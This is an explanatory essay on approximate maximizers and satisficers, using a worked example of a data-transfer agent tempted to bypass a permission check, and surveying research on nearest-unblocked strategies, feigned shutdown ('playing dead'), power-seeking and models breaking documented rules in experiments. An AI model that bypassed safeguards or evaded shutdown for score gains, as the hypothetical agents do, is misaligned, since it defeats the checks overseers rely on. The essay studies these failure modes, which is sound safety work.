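# Approximate Maximizers and Small Gains from Circumventing Restrictions

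## Why an exact maximizer defeats a restriction for a small gain

An exact maximizer always takes the action that gives it the highest numerical score, so it will get around a safety restriction whenever doing so raises its score, however slightly. This problem is why people who work on AI safety are interested in approximate maximizers, which pursue a score but don't always take the highest-scoring action. Real agents are not exact maximizers, and whether this makes them any safer depends on how their behavior differs from exact maximization.

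The ideal comes from decision theory. An *action* there is anything the agent can choose to do, up to and including a long plan. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the usual formal version. The world may be in any of several states ω, the agent assigns each state a probability p(ω), and an action f yields a utility f(ω) in each. The *expected utility* of the action is the average of those utilities, weighted by probability:

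E(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω)

An *exact maximizer* always takes an action whose expected utility no other available action exceeds. The mathematical name for this choice is the arg-max.

Designers have to specify the utility, and they seldom manage to write down everything they care about. The agent therefore gets a *proxy utility*, a score that stands in for their wishes and may omit some of them. *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a world with L attributes and a proxy that includes only J of them, and proves that if optimization of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. In the model, optimization moves resources from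 the attributes the proxy omits to the ones it includes.

A *restriction* is a rule, check or barrier that designers place on an agent's actions, often to protect things the score omits. A *circumventing action* achieves the agent's goal by defeating or bypassing the restriction.

### The nightly transfer

Suppose an agent runs a data transfer every night, and its designers assign a utility of 1 if the data arrive by the deadline and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability of being on time. Before each transfer, a permission check must confirm that the agent may read the files. The best plan that includes the check has an expected utility of 0.990, which means ten late nights in a thousand, perhaps half of them because the check hangs. A plan that bypasses the check has an expected utility of 0.995, a gain of 0.005.

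The exact maximizer bypasses the check. It would do the same if the gain were 0.000001, because arg-max depends only on the order of the scores, and 0.990001 is greater than 0.990, just as 0.995 is. Only an exact tie would leave the choice undetermined. A gain of 0.000001 amounts to one extra punctual transfer in a million nights, or roughly 2,700 years, and the agent would bypass the check every night to get it. Doubling all the expected scores, or taking their logarithms, changes the gaps between them but not the choice.

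Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why a bounded goal does not limit the effort an agent puts into achieving it. (Arbital was a reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, published much of his thinking about alignment.) In its example, an agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent gains nothing from more pink cars, but it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above a plan with a 0.999 chance. In an uncertain world, some further precaution can nearly always raise that chance slightly. For an agent with one transfer to finish, bypassing a permission check is such a precaution, even though the agent has no reason to run extra transfers.

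### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the circumventing action is available, the agent knows about it, and the score leaves out the harm the action does.

Designers can reduce the bypass's availability directly, by blocking or penalizing it. A penalty of 0.01 takes the bypass from 0.995 down to 0.985, below the compliant plan. The agent's search then moves on to the next option in the ranking, say a transfer through a backup account that the check does not cover, at 0.994. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives an imaginary example. An AI with the goal of human happiness plans to administer heroin, its programmers add a penalty for heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine, then to a new, unlisted drug, then to paying people to administer the drugs. Each patch holds until the agent can think of more options. The page says to expect this pattern when the agent searches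 for whatever leads to its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a forbidden action, and the agent has no complete specification of what its designers value. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition, since a programmer can examine every square. A computer network with accounts, caches and scheduled jobs is much closer to the rich case.

In the comments below that page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that "maximize X, minus some patches" looks doomed, and therefore expects reasonable people to build something else. Yudkowsky suspects that they really disagree about whether advanced agents will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options. He expects that they will, even in designs meant to avoid it. The exchange does not settle this question, and the answer greatly affects how widely the arg-max argument applies.

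An agent cannot choose the bypass if it has never thought of it. But this ignorance is a poor safeguard for the check when developers are trying to make the agent more capable.

The remaining problem is that the score omits a harm, which is not due to maximization as such. If the bypass leaked data on one night in a hundred, and the score counted a leak as heavily as a missed deadline, the bypass would score 0.995 − 0.010 = 0.985 and the exact maximizer would leave the check alone. It would do so even if leaving the check alone scored only slightly higher. Neth discusses a model in which this happens, the Off-Switch Game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot tries to maximize a human's utility without being sure what that utility is. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human veto it. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant called Rob considers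 booking Alice a hotel whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright has an expected utility of 40. Proposing the booking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice says no in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. Rob therefore defers to Alice for a gain of 0.5.

A small chance of error can reverse such a slight preference. Neth points out that Rob may mishear Alice, and on these numbers a mishearing rate slightly above 1.2 percent makes booking outright score higher. A small error in the score can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate goal, worth nothing in itself, or go on to a final goal worth a large reward M, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy wrongly assigns the intermediate goal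 a reward of even M/20, the policy with the highest average score is to stay at the intermediate goal forever.

### The non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky's response to this family of problems is a design rule, Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which states that operators and AI should never come into conflict. Designers should therefore not run a computation that searches for ways round their safeguards, even if they are confident that it will find none. If they expect the search to fail, they are relying on having imagined every route it could find, and even if they have, the search wastes computing power. Barriers are still useful, like the containment shell of a nuclear power station, which engineers build even though their plan for the reactor does not include a meltdown.

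Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to meet the requirement, directing and limiting, and a fallback, opposing. Directing means giving the agent goals such that its designers would be content for any search in the domain to succeed. For the nightly transfer, the score would not count a transfer without permission as a success. Limiting means that the agent does not search the domain at all, so it never scores plans about the permission system. Opposing means hardening the check so that attempts to bypass it fail, and it should be used in addition to the other two.

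How to build such an agent is an open problem, according to Arbital's account of the principle. A general search for ways to achieve a goal includes smaller searches that nobody asked for. An agent looking for what delays the transfer will find the check, because the check is one of the causes. Writing the safeguard into the utility function tends to move the conflict elsewhere. For example, if the agent gets utility from the existence of a shutdown button, it has a reason to keep people from pressing it. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky therefore recommends a fairly modest aim for most safeguards. The agent should leave them alone and have no incentive to change how they work. It would be nicer if the agent wanted them to work better, but that brings complications of its own, such as an agent that shuts itself off "extra hard".

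### Three meanings of "imperfect"

A more hopeful reply is that no real agent is an exact maximizer. Neth gives two reasons to doubt that real AI systems are: maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable, and nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for doing so.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave language models the same questions and coding tasks, then divided their error into bias, the tendency to go wrong in one consistent direction, and variance, the scatter between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Such an agent might bypass the check on some nights and fail in a quite different way on others. But Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in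 their tasks had no meaningful faults, and they worry that with a faulty objective, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The transfer agent's objective is faulty, so the main result is less reassuring in its case.

Today's agents are imperfect, but they still sometimes break rules. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models tasks that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. The models broke the rule in 29.2 percent of runs, and in 58.3 percent when prompts told them to keep going until the work was done.

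Theory also gives reason for caution, because a tendency to keep options open does not require optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, while granting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. In their illustration, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach one of two fruits. A player that picks among the three outcomes at random survives two times in three, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Their proofs depend on whether changing an agent's settings can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. Many decision procedures, from exact maximization to random choice, have this property.

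Part of the difficulty is that "imperfect" can mean at least three things, and they bear on the permission check quite differently.

Approximate maximization can mean a tolerance on the score. An agent is *epsilon-optimal* if its expected proxy utility is within a fixed amount, epsilon (ε), of the best achievable. For an agent that acts over time, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the traditional condition: V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s, where V\* is the best achievable value from that state and V^π is the value that the agent's policy π achieves. A *satisficer* instead accepts any action whose expected proxy utility reaches a fixed threshold, say 0.95; the definition doesn't specify which acceptable action it takes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) distinguishes epsilon-optimal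 agents from agents that have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount on future rewards. The distinction is useful because an agent with wrong beliefs may still be an exact maximizer. Such an agent takes whichever action it believes scores highest, so the arg-max argument applies to it unchanged.

"Imperfect" can also mean making errors in choosing. Suppose that each night the transfer agent makes new estimates of both plans' scores, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.01, and takes the plan with the higher estimate. It will bypass the check on about 64 percent of nights. With errors a tenth of that size, it will comply on about two nights in ten thousand. Larger errors bring the rate of bypassing down towards one half but never below it, because they weaken the agent's preference for bypassing without making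 it favour compliance. Errors large enough to bring the rate close to one half also leave the agent hardly able to tell a good plan from a somewhat worse one.

Finally, designers can limit how strongly the score selects among actions. For this they need a *baseline distribution*, a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as what a careful human would do in the agent's place. Suppose a trusted operator running the nightly transfer would bypass the check once in a million nights. The baseline probability of the bypass is then 0.000001, however well the bypass scores. A design such as the quantilizer, which draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of the baseline, can multiply that probability only by a limited factor.

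## Work out which actions a tolerance of epsilon leaves open

If bypassing the permission check is the agent's best-scoring plan and scores 0.005 more than complying, the agent may comply only if its tolerance epsilon is at least 0.005. It may also bypass the check, whatever the value of epsilon. A designer therefore can't rely on the tolerance to make the agent leave the check alone, even though bypassing it gains so little.

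Write U(a) for the expected proxy utility of an action a, and U\* for the best achievable. The *epsilon-optimal set* contains every action whose score is within ε of the best:

A_ε = {a : U(a) ≥ U\* − ε}, with ε ≥ 0

The exact maximizer's choice scores U\*, which is at least U\* − ε for any nonnegative ε, so the set always contains that choice. Raising ε can add actions to the set but never removes any.

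In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner proves the same two facts for policies, which are rules that assign an action to every state. He also shows that if all rewards lie between b and c, every policy qualifies once the tolerance per step reaches c − b. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 1 per step permits every policy.

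### The tolerance against the gain

Let g be the gain, so that the best compliant plan scores U\* − g.

If ε is at least g, the set contains both the best compliant plan and the best circumventing one, so the agent may do either. If ε is smaller than g, every compliant plan scores at most U\* − g, which is below the cutoff of U\* − ε, so every action left in the set circumvents the restriction.

For the nightly transfer, a tolerance of 0.01 puts the cutoff at 0.985. The bypass (0.995), the transfer through the unchecked backup account (0.994) and the compliant plan (0.990) all pass. A tolerance of 0.001 raises the cutoff to 0.994, and only the two circumventing plans pass. Someone who tightens the tolerance to get fewer late transfers therefore leaves the agent with no compliant option.

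The cutoff also depends on the score of the best plan the agent can find. With a tolerance of 0.006, the compliant plan passes by 0.001. If the agent later discovers a bypass that scores 0.998, the cutoff rises to 0.992 and the unchanged compliant plan no longer passes. To choose ε with confidence, the designer would need to know the score of the best possible bypass, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

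A tolerance can undo a protection that works on an exact maximizer. Suppose the designers extend the penalty of 0.01 to every circumventing plan. The compliant plan then scores 0.005 higher than the bypass, so an exact maximizer complies. An agent with a tolerance of 0.004 must also comply, but one with a tolerance of 0.006 may still choose the bypass.

A tolerance of ε guarantees compliance only if the best compliant plan beats the best circumventing one by more than ε. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) applies a similar requirement to whether an agent shuts down. It defines an environment as safe for given values of N and ε if *every* ε-optimal policy reaches a shutdown state within N steps on average. Requiring every ε-optimal policy to comply also seems the right standard for the permission check, and the transfer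 agent fails it at every value of ε.

### If the agent randomizes

An agent may also choose between plans at random, with the tolerance applying to its average score. This allows a little compliance even when ε is smaller than the gain.

Let p be the probability that the agent circumvents the restriction. When it does, it scores at most U\*. When it complies, it scores at most U\* − g. Its expected score is therefore at most

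pU\* + (1 − p)(U\* − g) = U\* − (1 − p)g

The expected shortfall is at least (1 − p)g. If the shortfall may not exceed ε, then (1 − p)g ≤ ε, and for a positive gain this gives

p ≥ 1 − ε/g

With ε = 0.001 and g = 0.005, the agent must circumvent the check with probability at least 0.8, or on about 292 nights a year. It can reach this minimum by mixing the best bypass with the best compliant plan, but the tolerance also allows it to bypass the check every night.

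| Tolerance ε | Lowest permitted score | May the agent always comply? | Minimum probability of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | No | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.994 | No | 0.8 |
| 0.0025 | 0.9925 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.004 | 0.991 | No | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.990 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | Yes | 0 |

The maximum probability is 1 in every row. The tolerance must be at least 0.004999995, almost the whole gain, to permit a rate as low as the trusted operator's one night in a million.

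The bound depends on the tolerance applying to the average over the plans the agent might draw. A stricter rule could require each of those plans to be within ε of the best. If ε is smaller than the gain from circumvention, an agent under that rule could never comply with the restriction.

### Per night or over the whole plan

"Within 0.01 of the best" is ambiguous for an agent that acts repeatedly, because the 0.01 may apply to each step or to the total. The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the check.

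Theorists usually add up rewards over time with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes each step count for slightly less than the one before. If an agent may fall short by ε at every step, its total shortfall can reach

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times ε.

Suppose the transfer agent plans over an endless series of nights with this discount factor. Complying every night gives a shortfall of 0.005 a night, or 0.5 in total after discounting. A tolerance of 0.01 per night allows a total shortfall of 1, so the agent may comply forever. If the tolerance is 0.01 for the whole plan, the agent may comply on the first two nights, for a shortfall of 0.005 + 0.00495 = 0.00995, but a third compliant night would exceed the limit. If the agent instead bypasses with the same probability every night, that probability must be at least 0.98 under this tolerance, by the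 randomized bound.

What a tolerance allows also depends on when the designers measure the total. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which concerns agents with several rewards in order of priority, applies its tolerances to a policy's whole return. If the designers of the transfer agent measured that return from the first night only, the agent could bypass the check for 390 nights and comply from then on, because discounting would have shrunk the cost of permanent compliance to just under 0.01. The traditional definition, which *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) also uses, is more demanding because it applies the tolerance from every state. On the 391st night, permanent compliance would again cost 0.5, so the more demanding definition rules out this plan and, in this case, protects the check less.

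Turner uses a per-step tolerance because total values often grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Anyone who compares tolerances from different papers has to convert them first.

The same conversion applies to errors in planning. Many planning algorithms estimate the value of each state, then repeatedly update the estimate by looking one step ahead. The size of the change in an update, called the Bellman residual, indicates how far the estimates are from settling. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) gives the well-known bound on the resulting error, which is the largest residual divided by 1 − γ. For tasks that end, the expected number of steps can replace 1/(1 − γ). If a transfer takes 40 steps and the residual is 0.001, the error over the whole transfer could be as large as 0.04, eight times the gain from the bypass. An engineer who knows only that the planner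 is accurate to 0.001 per step cannot tell whether the agent's real tolerance is larger or smaller than the gain.

### A small shortfall can hide a large harm

It is tempting to think that if two plans score almost the same, it can't matter much which one the agent takes. This would be true if the score counted everything. Let C(a) be the *hidden cost* of an action, meaning the harm that the proxy utility omits. What the designers care about is then

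W(a) = U(a) − C(a)

The tolerance constrains U(a) but not C(a). Suppose each bypass has a 1 percent chance of exposing private files, and the designers consider an exposure as bad as 50 late transfers. The hidden harm C(a) of a bypass is then 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. By the designers' values, the bypass is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495 and the compliant plan is worth 0.990. The bypass is therefore worse by 0.495, even though it scores 0.005 higher. If an exposure were ten times as bad, neither score would change.

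A small difference in score would limit the harm only if the designers knew how the two were related, for instance that the hidden harm never exceeds ten times the difference in score. If they knew of such a limit for file permissions, they would have little need for a check.

Gunter and colleagues state the problem mathematically. They start from an environment that is safe by their definition and ask what happens when it changes slightly. They measure the change with a distance that treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. They prove that a sufficiently small change preserves safety with slightly worse bounds, so every policy within ε/2 of the best still shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. The proof requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown.

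The result fails without this condition, in a case they call "playing dead". They add a state in which the agent appears to have shut down but can leave with a small probability at each step, for a small reward. The new environment is very close to the old one by their measure, and the agent follows the same path as before until it reaches the false shutdown. It stays there for a long time and then resumes. No near-optimal policy ever truly shuts down. The construction is rather blunt, because every route to shutdown now leads to the imitation instead, so no other policy could shut down either. It still shows that rewards and behaviour can look nearly the same after the property the designers wanted has been lost.

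Their safety guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. They point out that an agent that eventually shuts down may first resist shutdown for a while. And a designer can make any environment count as safe by giving every action a 1-in-N chance of ending the run, though few people would accept that as a solution.

### Turner's theorem on near-optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) assumes perfectly optimal agents. In an appendix to his thesis, Turner relaxes this assumption and shows that some of the conclusions still hold when the tolerance is small enough.

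The results use a formal measure of *power*, the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. The power of a state s is an average over reward functions, drawn from some distribution with bounded rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*_R(s, γ) is the highest total reward obtainable from s under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

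An agent that falls short of the optimum gets less reward from each state. Turner therefore defines a second quantity, the average reward the agent achieves when it follows some ε-optimal policy for each reward function. This average can be lower than the state's full power, but by no more than ε.

Theorem F.295 compares two actions, a and a′. Suppose that, for some k ≥ 1, the average power of the states a leads to is more than k times that of the states a′ leads to. Then there is a positive ε for which the same inequality holds with the achieved quantity in place of full power, whichever ε-optimal policies the agent follows.

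Let δ be the power after a minus k times the power after a′. Imperfect choices can lower the first term by at most ε. They can't raise the second term, which is subtracted, so the difference is still at least δ − ε. This is positive whenever ε is less than δ. For example, if a leads to the state with a power of 2/3, a′ leads to shutdown and k is 1, then δ is 1/6, and any tolerance below 1/6 preserves the order.

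Turner writes that ε may be extremely small and that the results "do not seem very practically interesting". He refers readers who want a more practical extension to his work on retargetable decision-makers. In the toy example, the permitted tolerance is a sixth of the reward scale, but the theorem does not guarantee one that large in a realistic environment.

A more serious limit is that the theorem compares the positions that two actions lead to, but doesn't establish whether an ε-optimal agent will take the action that leads to more power. A companion result, Theorem F.310, partly addresses this by assuming that a is more likely than a′ to be optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. For a small enough ε, it is then also more likely that *some* ε-optimal policy takes a than that some ε-optimal policy takes a′. But an agent may have many ε-optimal policies, and Turner notes that a tie-breaking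 rule could make it seek power less often than these probabilities suggest. If ε is large enough, both probabilities are 1, because every reward function has an ε-optimal policy that takes a and another that takes a′. Likewise, the transfer agent has an ε-optimal policy for each action once ε reaches the gain.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting what an agent will do from averages over reward functions. An agent acts on its own values. If they favour shutting down, we learn little about the agent from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would favour staying on. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By Turner's way of counting, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. Either designers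 have an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to what the agent would do.

This seems a fair objection to using such theorems as forecasts, and it applies to the near-optimal versions as much as to the original. It does not affect the calculations for the nightly transfer, which use one known score instead of averaging over many possible ones. Another of Thorstad's points does affect them. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the terms used here, his utility includes the harm. An agent whose score also included the harm might gain nothing from the bypass, and then the choice of ε would matter much less.

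### A ceiling on utility is not a tolerance

A ceiling on utility, which the transfer agent and the pink-car agent both have, restrains an agent less than a tolerance might. The ceiling applies to the utility of outcomes, but the agent ranks its plans by expected utility, so it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance. According to Arbital, the agent will use all the energy in the universe if for every prospect there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy.

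The scores of the two pink-car plans differ by 0.0009, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.001 may choose either one, even though it still ranks one above the other.

The ceiling and the tolerance work better together. No plan can score above 1 and the compliant plan scores 0.990, so no bypass can beat it by more than 0.010. A tolerance of 0.01 on each night's score therefore keeps the compliant plan in the set whatever bypass the agent discovers later. Without a ceiling, no fixed tolerance could guarantee this.

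A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 gives the same assurance more simply, because its cutoff doesn't move when the agent finds something better. The compliant plan scores 0.990, so it passes. But as Arbital points out about this kind of rule, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, however extreme its measures.

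## Find out what decides among the good-enough actions

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may run the nightly transfer with the permission check (a score of 0.990), through the unchecked backup account (0.994) or by bypassing the check (0.995). All three plans meet the threshold, so the agent's choice depends on its *selection rule*, meaning whatever decides among acceptable actions. The agent has a selection rule even if its designers never thought about one and it is only a side effect of how the planner works.

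Some alignment researchers therefore object that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. An agent that needs only a 0.95 chance of an on-time transfer could follow the documented procedure, but it could also copy every password on the network first, or build a second agent that maximizes the score. A threshold doesn't limit a satisficer to the minimum that the job requires, although people tend to picture it behaving that way. Designers who want the minimum have to add it as a further requirement.

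### Taking the first acceptable option

The economist Herbert Simon, who named satisficing, did specify a selection rule. His decision-maker has to search for options, starting with an *aspiration level*, an idea of how good an option they should find, and takes the first option that reaches it. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) contrasts this with classical theory, in which a decision-maker knows every option and can work out the consequences of each.

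Simon's 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, applies the rule to someone selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable and may have to answer each offer before the next one arrives. The buyers determine the order of the offers, so the rule determines which offer the seller accepts. In chess, a player who finds a move that forces checkmate generally plays it without worrying about whether another move would do the same. Simon concedes that the choice between such moves is "very hard to predict", because there is no theory of the order in which players examine them.

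The transfer agent is more like the chess player. Its designers can look up the threshold in a configuration file, but the planner determines the order of search. If the planner starts with the documented procedure, the agent finds that it scores 0.990, stops searching and complies. It never looks at the bypass, and would comply even if the bypass scored 1. If the planner sorts candidate plans by estimated score, highest first, the bypass heads the list and the agent takes it. That agent satisfices by Simon's definition but does what a maximizer would do. If the planner starts with whatever worked last night, the agent will repeat that plan indefinitely, whether it complies or uses the bypass.

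Some learning algorithms build this kind of habit into their formulas. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse one that gives each option i the value

I_i = ρ_i (r_i − S)

Here ρ_i is the share of past trials in which the agent chose option i, r_i is the option's average reward so far, and S is the aspiration level. The agent takes the option with the highest value. Suppose the transfer agent has complied on 900 nights and bypassed the check on 100, and the average rewards match the plans' scores. With S = 0.95, complying has a value of 0.9 × 0.040 = 0.036 and bypassing has a value of 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045. The agent complies, and each compliant night increases the share of trials in which it has complied. If it had bypassed on 900 nights and complied on 100, it would go on bypassing.

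The pattern changes if the designers demand a perfect record and set S = 1. Neither plan reaches that level, so both values are negative, at −0.009 for complying and −0.0005 for bypassing. The agent now bypasses the check, because below the aspiration level the formula favours whichever plan the agent has tried less. It never settles on one plan. With only these two plans, their values even out when it bypasses the check on two nights in three. Shinriki and colleagues likewise find that exploration does not settle when the aspiration level is unattainable. They also define an "optimal" level, halfway between the expected rewards of the best and second-best options. For the transfer agent that level is 0.9945, which only the bypass reaches, so satisficing at this level is the same as maximizing.

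Aspiration levels can also change. According to Simon, they rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. In the long run, this might make satisficing equivalent to optimal choice, if the effort of searching is counted. A rising threshold would be bad for the permission check, because after a year of easy nights it might have climbed from 0.95 to 0.992, and the compliant plan would no longer pass.

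A difficult night could have the same effect. Suppose heavy traffic cuts the compliant plan's score to 0.94. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposes that a decision-maker who finds nothing satisfactory can lower the aspiration level or search for options they had not considered, and that more persistent decision-makers search more. A transfer agent that lowers its threshold will comply, while a persistent one will search for other options and may find the bypass. The experiments by Lee and colleagues are consistent with this, since prompts to keep going led to more rule-breaking.

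### Random choice and random error

An agent might instead choose uniformly at random among the acceptable plans. With one compliant plan and two circumventing ones, it circumvents the check on average two nights in three. With n compliant plans and m circumventing ones, the probability that it circumvents the check is m/(m + n). If the check misses another 98 accounts on the network, and a transfer through any of them scores above 0.95, that probability rises to 100/101, or about 99 percent.

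This probability depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. Counting a transfer at each of sixty start times as a separate plan doesn't change the probability if every route has the same sixty start times. If only the compliant route is split into many versions, the agent looks much safer even though the check is no stronger.

Occasional error protects the check even less. Suppose an agent takes its best plan on 95 percent of nights and errs on the other 5 percent. It circumvents the check at least 95 percent of the time, about 347 nights a year. The true rate may be higher, because the agent can also circumvent the check when it errs. If an erring agent picks uniformly among the three plans, the rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 2/3, or about 98 percent. The size of the gain does not affect these rates. To match the trusted operator's rate of one night in a million, the agent would have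 to err practically every night and comply with the check nearly every time it erred.

Some agents make fewer errors when more is at stake. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent, one of the types that Turner and Tadepalli analyse, chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the action's expected utility and T is a temperature that sets how randomly the agent chooses. If its only options are the bypass and the compliant plan, whose expected utilities differ by 0.005, it bypasses the check 99.3 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.001 and 73 percent of the time at 0.005. Higher temperatures move the rate towards 50 percent, just as larger errors in estimating the scores do.

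All these agents choose a plan, possibly the wrong one, and then carry it out competently. An agent that typed random commands, by contrast, would hardly ever complete a bypass or a transfer. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

### Limited search

An agent with little computing power may never find the bypass. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 is a working bypass, and the agent examines 100 random candidates a night. Its chance of finding a bypass is about 1 percent a night. If it examines 10,000 candidates, the chance is 63 percent, and with 100,000 it is above 99.99 percent. An agent that remembers what it finds doesn't need the extra computing power, because it only has to find a bypass once. At 100 candidates a night, it has a 63 percent chance of having found one after 100 nights.

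Turner and Tadepalli give an example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns by trial and error, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whichever items its designers reward. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will leave the first one if a sword is worth more than a key, so its designers can get it to leave by changing the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were safe to train for much the same reason that DQN stays in the first room. Avoiding shutdown might well have served those agents' goals, but they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions this required.

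Limited search keeps an agent from bypassing the check only if the bypass is harder to find than the compliant plan, and it may well be easier. When the check hangs, the error message might include the option that skips it, while the compliant plan requires writing to an administrator and waiting for an answer. An agent that stops searching early would find the bypass and miss the compliant plan, so more computing power might make the agent safer.

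Simplifying the problem has equally mixed effects. Simon also counts finding the exact optimum of a simplified model of the world as satisficing. Such an agent is an exact maximizer inside its model, so its behavior depends heavily on what the model leaves out. If the model omits the backup account, the agent won't use that account, but if the model omits the permission system, the agent will treat every route to the files as equally legitimate and take the fastest.

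### Turner and Tadepalli's argument from retargeting

The accidents so far are each particular to one agent, but Turner and Tadepalli look for something that many ways of choosing have in common. In their Pac-Man example, suppose death and the two fruits, a cherry and an apple, are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign these utilities, and the table gives Pac-Man's probability of survival under each. The Boltzmann-rational player has temperature 1, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

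| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The maximizer survives in four cases out of six. The satisficer always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0, because only the two fruits pass its threshold. In the other four cases, death and one fruit pass, so it survives half the time.

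Every column averages two-thirds. These players choose based only on the utilities, and each outcome takes every value equally often over the six assignments, so each outcome gets a third of the total probability. Two of the three outcomes require survival. A threshold of 7 would make the satisficer choose like the maximizer, and a threshold of 0 would give it a two-thirds chance of survival in every row, but its average would be the same in both cases.

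The formal argument works by swapping utilities. In one case where the maximizer dies, death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple instead makes it choose the apple. The same two swaps work for the other case in which it dies, and the four resulting cases are all different. So at least two assignments lead to survival for each one that leads to death.

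Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing *retargetable* if swaps like these can redirect it. If n different swaps each redirect the choice from set A to set B, and the results never coincide, then at least n times as many variants of any utility function favour B as favour A. They prove this for maximizers, minimizers, Boltzmann-rational agents, satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform baseline, and agents that take the best of several random draws. Another theorem extends the result to any choice that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided B contains n copies of A.

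For the satisficer, two of the six assignments strictly favour survival and the other four are ties. This is a weaker result than the paper's caption to these figures suggests, which says that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival for every type of player. The theorem still holds, because it compares only the assignments with a strict preference, and none of them favours death.

They conclude that the tendency to keep options open comes from choosing actions by expected utility, so an agent that maximizes less strongly may still have it.

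Simon's own satisficing rule is an exception. It takes the first acceptable outcome it finds, whereas Turner and Tadepalli, who cite him, define a satisficer that chooses at random among the acceptable outcomes. The order of search can depend on things other than utility. Suppose Pac-Man always considers death first and accepts anything worth at least 3. He accepts death in the four of six cases where it is worth 5 or 10, and survives in the other two. If he considers death last, he survives in all six, because at least one fruit is always worth 5 or more. A fixed search order can therefore reverse the tendency or strengthen it. Turner and Tadepalli give a cruder exception, a "stubborn" agent that makes the same choice whatever the utilities are.

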